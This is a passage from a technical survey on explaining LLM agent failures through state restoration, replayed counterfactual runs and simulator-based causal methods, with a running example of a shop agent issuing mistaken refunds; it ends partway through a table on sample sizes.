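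Something similar happened in one of their recorded runs, where the agent paid several late-delivery refunds and then sent a faulty email. Nine diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of the five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one of five placebo runs. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none in the placebo runs. Another changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three of the five placebo runs from that step succeeded.

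The shop could prevent the refund in run 52 equally well by forcing the agent to escalate at any of the first three steps, so the engineer couldn't use the success of this repair to identify which step caused the refund. Aspirin, similarly, can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. To find the decision that mattered, the engineer would have to compare the chance of a refund before and after each step when the agent chooses its own actions. The repair is still useful for finding where a safeguard would work.

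### Replacing a step or giving advice

Other methods also intervene in failed runs, but they differ in how much help they give the agent. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write three small corrections for each step, then recompute everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any of the three corrections leads to success:

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbb{1}[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k]$$

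This rule can blame a step by chance. If a stochastic agent would have succeeded in 20% of continuations anyway, three useless corrections would make the step look responsible 49% of the time. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, but it ran code to recompute the result only on the programming tasks. On the mathematics, web-search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Those predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

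*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the recorded conversation in place and adds a message. The method picks a suspect step, writes a repair for that diagnosis, and replays the run with the repair. If the outcome changes, it uses the difference between the two runs to revise the choice of step. The experiments include placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step as controls. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the real repairs ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so the comparison changes the agent's policy along with the repair.

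*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works on teams of agents in which an orchestrator plans the task and instructs the others. It splits a failed session wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reason. For each part, a model guesses what went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction. The system then resumes three times from a saved state. The guess counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the edit but make little or no progress.

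Across three sets of research tasks, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen, so the result didn't show whether the guess about the failure was right. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each rescue the same task, so they doubt that every failure has a single responsible step.

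DoVer's edits turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at the research tasks into successes, and 49% on the GSMPlus maths problems. DoVer had no placebo runs for comparison, in which the agents resume from a saved state with nothing changed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) included them on GSMPlus, using the same agent framework. The placebo rescued 42.1% of failures and repairing a mistake rescued 49.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two papers used different failed runs, but the comparison suggests that many of the maths failures DoVer repaired may have needed only a second try. Repair clearly mattered in other settings. For two teams of agents answering multiple-choice questions, the placebo rescued 1% of failures, while repair rescued 42% for one team and 47% for the other.

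*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace to separate these two kinds of success. It restarts the system and feeds it the recorded answers of its models and tools up to a chosen step, then lets it run live with an added instruction that describes the symptom, for example that the agent is repeating itself. Of 536 failures, one such intervention repaired 20.15%, restarting the whole task up to three times repaired 6.90%, and one intervention at a random step repaired 3.73%. But the random-step version didn't describe the symptom to the agent, so the gain over it could come from a better choice of step, the description, or both.

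A restarted run can count as a success even if it never finds the information it needs. In one case, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages that the agents retrieved in the original run didn't contain the necessary records. The restarted run didn't find the records either, but it answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted as correct. The agents said in their answer that they were relying on general historical patterns. An outcome function that also required the weather records would have counted the run as a failure.

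## Can the agent be put back exactly where it was?

To redraw the second step of run 52, the shop has to recreate the moment before the agent asked the customer about her colleague. If the recreated moment differs from the original, the 100 continuations start from a situation the agent was never in.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish three things to restore. The history is everything the agent can read, such as the ticket and the result of the order lookup. The environment state is the files and databases the agent acts on. The process state belongs to the running programs and includes open files and the position of each random number stream. A program that had used 50 numbers from a stream must continue with the 51st.

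An agent that only writes text can be put back by deleting the end of the conversation. An agent that edits files or installs software also leaves changes on a computer. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* why files and running programs must be restored together. Restoring only the files leaves a program with contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the program leaves it with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

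### Three ways back

| Method | What the software does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Saves the state and loads it again later | Anything outside the saved part |
| Re-execution | Starts afresh and repeats the recorded actions without asking the model | Actions whose results depend on chance or have changed since |
| Recorded results | Returns stored answers instead of calling the model or the tools | Anything the original run did not do |

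Restoring a snapshot can fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to restore AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, by copying its database files back, but AppWorld went on using a copy of the databases in memory. It reported no error, and only a comparison of the restored contents with the saved ones revealed the problem.

Re-execution rebuilds the state by repeating the agent's actions, so nobody has to list what to save. But it takes longer for later steps, and the rebuilt state still needs checking. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to return agents to 590 points in AppWorld, and checked that the recorded code was the same each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that the same code can lead to different states, and that nobody measured whether this had happened.

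In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use recorded results to test repairs. Their software stores the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer has marked. Later it runs some of these live with new code and returns the recorded outputs for the rest. In one of their six test incidents, an agent had issued a refund with an amount taken from the order number. The software replayed the model's faulty request and ran the refund tool live, first without a limit on the amount and then with one. As intended, the test failed without the limit and passed with it. The other five incidents gave the same pattern. The agents were small and used a deterministic stand-in for the model, so these results show that the mechanism works but show little about how often it would catch real faults.

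Recorded results are less useful for explaining an agent, because once the agent does something new, there is no recorded result to give it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a hosted model repeat some recorded episodes, 52 of its 56 calls no longer matched the recorded path.

### Copies that agree with each other

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested how faithful a snapshot is when tools fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points in tasks from the AgentCE-Bench benchmark, then continued each task without a language model, using a fixed script of correct actions that retried any failed call. They compared the live run with five copies restored from the same snapshot, each started with the live run's seed.

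The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. They differed from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed. The snapshot had not recorded how far the live run had got through its random numbers, so every copy started the series from the beginning and drew the same wrong numbers. The researchers calculated that unrelated random numbers would have caused differences in about 45% and 84% of the states. The actual shares were not much lower, at 38% and 83%.

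When the software also saved and restored its position in the random number stream, every difference disappeared. Replaying the recorded actions worked too, because it drew the same random numbers as the original run.

The problem did not show up in the final scores, which matched in all 24 states in every condition because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. A language model might react differently to an unexpected failure, for example by giving up or trying another tool, but the experiment did not measure this.

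### How exact must it be?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate three standards that are easy to confuse:

- **The state was restored.** A restored copy and the original agree, at a measured rate, when the same fixed script continues from both. Every explanation that restarts a run needs this.
- **The continuation is identical.** With the same random draws, the restored run repeats the original exactly. The auditor needs this if she asks whether run 17, with the same luck, would have ended in a refund without the sentence about the colleague. Otherwise she cannot separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of new luck.
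- **The continuations have the same distribution.** With fresh draws, runs from the restored state end in a refund as often as runs from the original state would. This is enough for the engineer who wants to know how much step 2 raised the chance of a refund.

The last two standards require the shop to handle the random stream differently. It should restore the stream's position to get an identical continuation, but give each continuation its own stream to measure a tendency. If all 100 continuations started from the same position, the simulated customer might give the same answer in every one, and the refund rate would reflect only what happens after that answer.

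Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate with each explanation. For an exact replay, the certificate gives the measured rate at which restored runs match a separate reference run. For a tendency, it shows that restored and live runs give the same results within a margin chosen in advance. The reference has to be the live run or one rebuilt by re-execution, because comparing copies with each other would not have exposed the faulty snapshots. Researchers should also show that their check can detect errors. In one such test, comparing digital fingerprints caught all 45 deliberate changes to saved states, but this method cannot detect anything the snapshot left out.

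The certificate is part of a wider reporting standard. Under this standard, anyone who attributes a failure to something in the agent's history should restore the state, remove or replace the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. A method that needs less computation would be acceptable if its results had been tested against such experiments. DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay already restart runs, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in any of them. ReplayRCA does verify its restored states before continuing. The standard is still a proposal, and the full experiment designed for it has not yet been run.

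A certificate matters less when placebo runs and corrected runs start from the same restored state, because the difference between them is valid for that state even if the restoration was slightly wrong. The certificate is still needed to apply the result to run 52.

### Replaying 71 failures

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested re-execution on a larger set of real agent runs. They re-executed the recorded code from all 71 failures among 147 AppWorld runs by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, without calling a model. They replayed each failure twice with the declared settings, including the seed, and twice more with those settings while also resetting the random number generator before every interaction, for a total of 284 replays.

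Liu and Lu accepted a replay only if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original in both attempts. By this standard, 42 of the 71 runs passed with the declared settings and 68 passed with the resets. Most of the 26-run gap came from differences in printed text, such as login tokens with different expiry times. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs passed with the declared settings and 70 with the resets, with one run unresolved. When they compared only the test results, 70 passed with each method.

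Ignoring the printed text on this basis would be risky. The recorded code ran the same way whatever appeared on the screen, but a live agent would read the new text and might act on it. But with the declared settings, the strict rule rejected all 20 runs that used more than one app, so a study that kept only the accepted runs would have explained mostly simple failures.

Replays can pass every check and still differ. In one case, both methods passed every check and the stored data were the same. Liu and Lu then added the same request for a password reset code to each replay. The replies matched, but the databases now held different data because the two random streams were at different positions. Setting both streams to the same position removed the difference, which was harmless because either reset code would have worked.

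Another difference in the same case affected whether added steps worked. One replay had collected 20 different login tokens, while the other had received the same token each time. Liu and Lu added a few lines of code that logged out with the latest token and then used the first one to create a playlist. This worked in the first replay and failed in the second. Methods that correct an agent's action also add steps, so they can depend on details that no check of the original run would cover.

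### Faster snapshots

Restoring a state hundreds of times can be slow. Dong and colleagues measured an average of 14.2 seconds per restore for a method that copies the files, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. Two existing systems that save whole virtual machines took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds to restore a state and about a second to save one.

DeltaBox is faster because it copies only what has changed. In the software-repair tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current files, sends later changes to a new layer on top, and keeps a paused copy of the running program. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the language model anyway. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the paused copy is no longer in memory. In a search that often backtracked,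 saving and restoring fell from 39–51% of the total time to 1–2%.

Restoring the agent for the shop's 400 continuations of run 52 would take about 95 minutes at 14.2 seconds each, or less than a second in total with DeltaBox. DeltaBox would not change the cost of the model calls. It restores only what is inside its sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works, so it would restore a random stream in the agent's own program but not one on a remote server.

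### Payments and emails

Restoring a snapshot cannot reverse a payment. If the shop ran its 100 continuations from step 2 with the real refund tool, it would pay about 38 more refunds and send the customer a confirmation for each. *DeltaBox* leaves such effects to the outside service, which would have to delay, cancel or compensate for the action. Few systems offer a way to do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

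Payment services often guard against accidental repeat payments with an idempotency key, a reference number that marks two requests as the same. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) explains that reusing the original key makes a repeated request harmless. If an agent rewrites the request, it may create a new key, and the service then treats the repeat as a new payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected reports from 12 agent frameworks of problems with repeated or leftover actions, including resent emails and duplicate charges. Many email tools have no idempotency key, and checking the sent folder before retrying is unreliable because a message may take a while to appear there.

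Keys also don't help much with explanations, because a continuation that refunds a different amount is a new payment. The shop should replace the refund tool with a mock, a stand-in that responds like the real tool but moves no money. If the mock always replies "refund issued", the agent may look up the order, find no refund and pay again, a mistake the real system would not have caused. A fixed reply also can't show whether a new safeguard works. When Chawla and Koul replaced every call with its recorded answer, their tests failed the repaired tools as well as the faulty ones. A working copy of the shop's order and payment systems avoids both problems, but someone has to build it and keep it up to date.

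### The model as part of the state

An exact continuation also requires the model to respond as it did before. Fixing the random seed controls only one of the layers of variation that Hydari and Iqbal describe. Thinking Machines showed that even at temperature 0, a hosted model's answers can depend on how busy the server is.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that an answer can also change when the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt, even if it handles one request at a time. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, the answer can also depend on how many chips share the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a few requests to a hosted model again, at temperature 1 with the original seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, while their own server reproduced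 all 34 responses.

An operator with its own server can remove most of this variation by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows the model down:

- In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, was 34% slower on average with an 8-billion-parameter model. The tests had the reuse of stored calculations switched off, so the cost in normal use may differ.
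- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together in SGLang. When just one of them needed a deterministic answer, the speed for all 11 fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, tested models with hundreds of billions of parameters in vLLM, another such program. Its deterministic mode processed up to 74% less text. For one of the models, generating the next token for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

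Newer designs have less overhead. CoRun gives the chips batches of a constant size, which reduced the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. It works best on a busy server because it fills empty places in the batch with useless work. LLM-42 generates text normally, then checks it and redoes any part that might vary. It checks only the requests that need a deterministic answer, which would suit a shop that investigates a few runs a month.

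Deterministic modes don't always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that models give to possible next tokens under different server conditions. The modes in vLLM and SGLang mostly passed with a Llama model, but every version tested gave some mismatches with a Gemma model. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a machine-checked proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes. Support for agents is also incomplete. In the training library verl, full determinism works only for single-turn runs, according to its documentation, *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*.

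The engineer doesn't need any of this to measure a tendency, because she wants fresh draws. She does need the same model, though, and the shop may not be able to keep it. Once a provider withdraws a version, the shop can still replay recorded text and actions, as Liu and Lu did without calling GPT-4o, but it can no longer find out what else the agent might have done at step 2. Sampling from a newer model would show that model's policy, which may be quite different. Effects measured before the withdrawal remain valid for the old version, but nobody can repeat the measurements or extend them to a new question. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because the shop can keep its own copy. For exact replay, the shop must also keep the same software and type of chip, because the guarantees of CoRun and Vosti no longer hold if either changes.

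## How are agents explained when their surroundings can be simulated?

A driving simulator stores the position and speed of every car, so software can restart a drive from any moment, any number of times. These reruns don't move money, send emails or injure anyone. Simulated vehicles, robots and game players are therefore much easier to experiment on than the shop's agent.

Most of these experiments describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations that can arise, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. The actions are what the agent can do, such as brake or change lanes. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each step, for example a small penalty for every second of driving and a large one for a collision. The next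 state depends on the past only through the current state, so a simulator can continue from that state without a record of earlier ones.

### Ranking causes across simulated worlds

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, software that answers questions about why an agent acted as it did. For example, a passenger might ask why a self-driving car moved to the left lane after another car cut in front of it and slowed down. CEMA rolls the simulation back to a moment before the lane change, then simulates what happens next 100 times. In each run, the other cars may head for different destinations, and the self-driving car may or may not change lanes.

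To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the average rewards in the worlds with and without it. Suppose the car reaches its destination in 12 seconds on average in the 60 worlds where it changes lanes and 15 seconds in the other 40, with no collisions in either group. CEMA would then answer that changing lanes saves time. (These figures are invented.)

To find causes, CEMA describes the other cars by yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "is slower than us". It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict whether the self-driving car changes lanes. It treats the features with the largest weights as the main causes. CEMA analyses the time before the lane change separately from the time during and after it, because the same behaviour can make a lane change more likely at one moment and less likely at another. In this example,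 it correctly found that the other car had cut in and was slowing down to turn right.

A feature can be correlated with an action without causing it. For example, whether the other car "is slower than us" depends partly on the self-driving car's own speed, which may increase because it has changed lanes. The feature could therefore be a result of the lane change as well as a cause. A more direct test would fix the other car's speed at two different values and count the lane changes at each.

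The main causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in all four driving scenarios tested. They stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues added irrelevant traffic, which brought one scenario to 20 vehicles and 180 features. To test how many simulations CEMA needs, the researchers drew 50 random samples at each sample size, from 5 to 100 simulated worlds. CEMA ranked the causes correctly even with few worlds, and more worlds made the differences between causes clearer.

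They also tested errors in the predictions of what other cars would do, by mixing those predictions with a uniform distribution. If a car has d options and the original probability of option i is θ, the new probability is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, setting α to 0.1 changes them to 0.83 and 0.17, and a very large α makes both almost 0.5. The weights of the causes changed little as α increased, which shows that CEMA tolerates predictions that are too uncertain. The experiment didn't test predictions that are confident and wrong, or simulated cars that brake faster than real ones.

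In a survey of 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones other participants had written. Such ratings can show that an explanation is clear and plausible, but the participants could not check whether it was true.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA can find causes only among the features its developers have listed. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses what to test instead. AXIS gives the model the user's question, four commands and a description of the drive.

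| Command | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| whatif | Makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time |
| remove | Takes a vehicle off the road from the start |
| add | Puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination |
| what | Reports what a vehicle is doing at a chosen time |

After each command, the model reads the result and writes a provisional explanation. It writes a final answer after at most ten rounds, though most models stopped sooner, after about five on average. To explain a lane change like the one above, the model might remove the car in front and find that the self-driving car now stays in its lane. It might then put the other car back, force the self-driving car to stay in its lane, and find that the drive becomes slower and less safe.

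Removing a car is an intervention, so its result is easier to interpret than CEMA's correlations. But the published algorithm runs only one simulation per command, so if the simulated cars behave partly at random, a different result may be due to chance.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, with up to three questions about each. For comparison, the same models explained the drives without using the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the correctness of every explanation from 1 to 5 against an expert's explanation. It also used the explanations to predict the car's destination and next action.

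| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Destination predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The paper reports that AXIS improved perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for all five models (the scores above give about 7% for DeepSeek-R1) and the accuracy of destination predictions by at least 23% for four of them. These are relative gains. GPT-4.1's 23%, for example, is a rise of 14 percentage points. That probably reflects three more correct predictions, since the published percentages are consistent with a total of 22 questions. Predictions of the next action became less accurate for three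 models. Without an explanation, the judge predicted 56% of destinations and 53% of next actions correctly.

The comparison of correctness is also biased towards AXIS. For each question, it uses the AXIS explanation from whichever round the judge scored highest, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. The best of several noisy scores is usually higher than a single score, even if the later rounds add nothing. A fairer test would use AXIS's final explanation or give the other model as many attempts.

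AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally, because the models never used the simulator to make a driver break the rules. It also did poorly with hidden vehicles. In one scenario, the self-driving car sees another car stop despite having priority, infers that something is coming from behind a building, and stops too. The models either missed hidden vehicles as a cause or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

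### Situations the agent can reach

An explanation can also describe a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. This is less helpful if the agent could never reach that situation. For example, in a simple game, an agent has to shoot a dragon, but a tree is in the way. The explanation "It would have shot if the tree were gone" is useful only if the agent can remove the tree, and in this game trees can grow back.

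Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads to the new situation. They give each sequence A a score, where lower is better:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

R is the number of actions in the sequence. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent then takes the action the user asked about. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

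RACCER builds a tree of possible futures. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, tries every action from its end, and simulates each resulting sequence 10 times to estimate S. After 300 rounds, it reports the best-scoring situation in which the agent takes the desired action.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network that generates altered situations directly. In the dragon game, the agent took the requested action in all of RACCER's situations but in only 58% of the network's, and 24% of the network's situations broke the rules of the game. RACCER found no altered situation for about a quarter of the requests, 123 in total. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

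Ten simulations per sequence are few when the search compares hundreds of sequences. A sequence that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of working in all ten, so the sequence the search selects will often look more reliable than it is. Simulating that sequence again with new random draws would give a fairer estimate.

In a study with 121 participants, people who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76% of the agent's actions, compared with 71% for people who saw the other method's explanations. They were no better at choosing which of two agents would finish the game faster or at lower cost. They chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

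### Actions that would have prevented a failure

RACCER works forward from the current situation, but an engineer investigating a crash wants to know what the agent should have done earlier. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for small changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented the failure. Each change must prevent the failure under the same random conditions as the original run, and is also tested under new conditions to measure how reliably it does so. The method therefore covers both readings of "it would have acted otherwise", with the original random draws and with new ones.

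ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best sequences found so far. It searches for changes that are few, small, late and reliable, and it returns several options because these aims can conflict. For example, one driver might prefer to avoid a crash by slowing down and another by changing lanes.

In a highway simulator, the agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of these crashes by changing some of the last five actions, and its solutions worked 85% of the time under new conditions. In a simulator of a tomato farm, it found a way to save the plant in all 62 failed runs, but the reported success rate in other weather was 0%. The 0% rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that harvesting earlier often prevented the failure, so the measurement may be faulty.

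ACTER's explanations did not help people understand crashes. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 participants ten examples, either with ACTER's alternative actions or with only the action that needed to change. In new examples, both groups identified the right action about 42% of the time. The group shown the alternatives corrected 17.0% of the crashes, compared with 18.5% for the other group, but felt more confident that they understood the agent.

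An evolutionary search can miss the best solution. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, calculate it exactly for processes with a small number of states and actions. They allow at most k changes to the recorded actions. Write h(s, r, c) for the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available, and â for the recorded action:

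$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,\hat a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\hat a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{a\ne \hat a}\big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\big]\Big\}$$

The first part keeps the recorded action, and the second makes the best available change, which uses one of the c changes. The software works backwards from the last step, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence. The result is a rule for choosing actions rather than a single sequence, because the altered run could develop in several ways.

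The probabilities P, computed with the Gumbel-max method, take into account what happened in the recorded run, so the best alternative can rely on hindsight. If a roulette ball lands on red, betting on red would have been better than betting on black, but the bet on black was not a mistake. Similarly, an alternative that relies on hindsight is not evidence that the agent chose badly.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients in therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes that a therapist could choose for a session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by at least 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%, mainly from replacing sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active at times when the depression was getting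 worse. A clinical researcher found this advice sensible.

Nobody can rerun a course of therapy, so the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from the same records. Each patient had at most 20 sessions, so the records contain an average of at most about 25 transitions for each combination of severity and theme. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that the severity score doesn't capture, which would make some themes look more or less effective than they are.

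### Dividing an effect among several agents

When several agents act together, changing one agent's action can also change what the others do later. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of a simulated patient with sepsis, for whom an AI system recommends treatments that a clinician can override. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. To explain how the override would have had this effect, they compared three situations.

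| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by the AI and clinician | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As recorded | 0 |
| Original | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 0.82 |

The later decisions account for 45.6% of the effect (0.374), and the override's influence on the patient's condition accounts for the remaining 54.4% (0.446). These shares depend on the order of the comparison and could differ if the treatment were changed first and the later decisions second.

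The researchers then use Shapley values to divide the first share between the AI and the clinician. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's later responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame, which leaves 26.5% for those responses. Measuring each agent's effect separately would not work, because in their tests the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

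These figures also depend on an assumption about how chance operates that no data can confirm. Triantafyllou and colleagues concede that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind, and suggest that ranges could replace exact figures. A precise share such as 73.5% is therefore a weak basis for assigning blame.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a crash. Reproducing the crash requires a sufficient explanation, a smallest set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. Preventing it requires a necessary explanation, a smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents that crash.

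In their example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash by themselves, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore changes nothing, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash. (Removing obstacle 6 would too, but that isn't informative.)

With 19 obstacles there are over 500,000 possible sets to remove, so the software needs a way to guide its search. It first removes 50 random sets and notes which removals prevent the crash. Each obstacle in a successful set gets a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest successful set that contains it. The software then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that it didn't need to remove.

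On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, the guided search took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs on average, depending on the track. Trying all sets from the smallest upwards took between 159 and 3,169. The guided search was faster in every setting, though sometimes only slightly, as on one track where it took 324 runs instead of 340.

Yaacov and colleagues also used necessary explanations to find small changes that prevent a crash, with limits of 100, 200, 300 and 400 simulation runs. They used a third of the runs to find the obstacles that mattered and the rest to try moving only those obstacles. With 400 runs, the method always succeeded in the simpler of two driving simulators. In the more realistic one it sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from previous simulations. It also usually needed smaller changes. On the tracks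 with 19 obstacles, though, its changes were about as large as DeCaF's when fewer runs were allowed.

The method assumes that the same obstacles always produce the same result, but with a stochastic driver the result can vary. The software would then have to compare crash rates over many runs for each set of obstacles, which would quickly use up a budget of 400.

### When the simulator is wrong

These methods explain how an agent behaves in a simulator, and running more simulations cannot correct errors in the simulator. Suppose real drivers let the self-driving car merge 50% of the time, but simulated drivers let it merge 70% of the time. An estimate from 100 runs will be about 70%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Increasing the number of runs to 10,000 reduces the standard error to half a point, but the estimate is still about 20 points too high.

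How much wrong predictions matter depends on the question. The self-driving car in CEMA's tests uses predictions of other cars to plan its route. If it changes lanes because it wrongly predicts that the car in front will turn right, that prediction is still the correct explanation of its decision. But CEMA also answers questions about what would have happened on the road. When a passenger asks whether entering a junction without stopping could have caused a collision, CEMA replies, "A collision would not have occurred." That answer could be false if the predictions were wrong.

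The driving tests of CEMA, AXIS, ACTER and necessary explanations could not reveal such errors, because both the original drives and the alternatives were simulated. Developers could check a simulator with a kind of placebo run, restarting it from situations recorded on real roads, changing nothing, and comparing the results with what actually happened next. A single drive would show little, but over many drives, simulated and real cars should brake, merge and crash at similar rates if the simulator is accurate.

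A simulator can pass this test and still be wrong about altered situations. For example, recordings of normal traffic contain little information about how drivers would react if the self-driving car suddenly stopped. Explanations are therefore more trustworthy when the interventions resemble events in the recordings.

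## How many runs does an explanation need, and what do they cost?

When the shop ran its agent 100 times with the sentence about the colleague and 100 times without it, the refund rates were 40% and 10%, a difference of 30 percentage points. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference typically varies between such experiments. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and each version of the ticket gets n runs, it is

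$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Each p(1−p) is the variance of a single run that scores 1 or 0. The variances add because the two sets of runs are independent, and averaging over n runs divides the sum by n. For the refund ticket, the standard error is √(0.33/100), or 5.7 points. About 95% of experiments give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference, so the shop can report an effect of 30 points, plus or minus 11. With 10 runs per version, the margin would be 36 points, so the shop couldn't rule out that the sentence had no effect.

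Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. A margin of 5 points would take about 500 runs per version, and a margin of 1 point almost 13,000.

Averaging over many cases can make up for having few runs of each. Canale and Soulis made five corrected runs and five placebo runs for each failure. With so few runs, an effect of 60 points can have a margin of error of about 50 points, which is too wide to tell us much about that failure. Their averages over 62 failures have margins of only about 10 points.

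The formula is unreliable when runs are few or a rate is close to 0 or 1. If the agent pays a refund in 0 of 100 runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never pays. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by using the Wilson interval for single rates, which gives 0 to 3.7% in this case. For 1 refund in 10 runs, the Wilson interval is 2% to 40%, while the simpler formula gives −9% to 29%.

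### Choosing the number of runs in advance

An engineer can also turn the formula around and calculate how many runs an experiment needs:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\ \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a change with no effect will appear to have an effect in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so an experiment will detect a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time.

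| Rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
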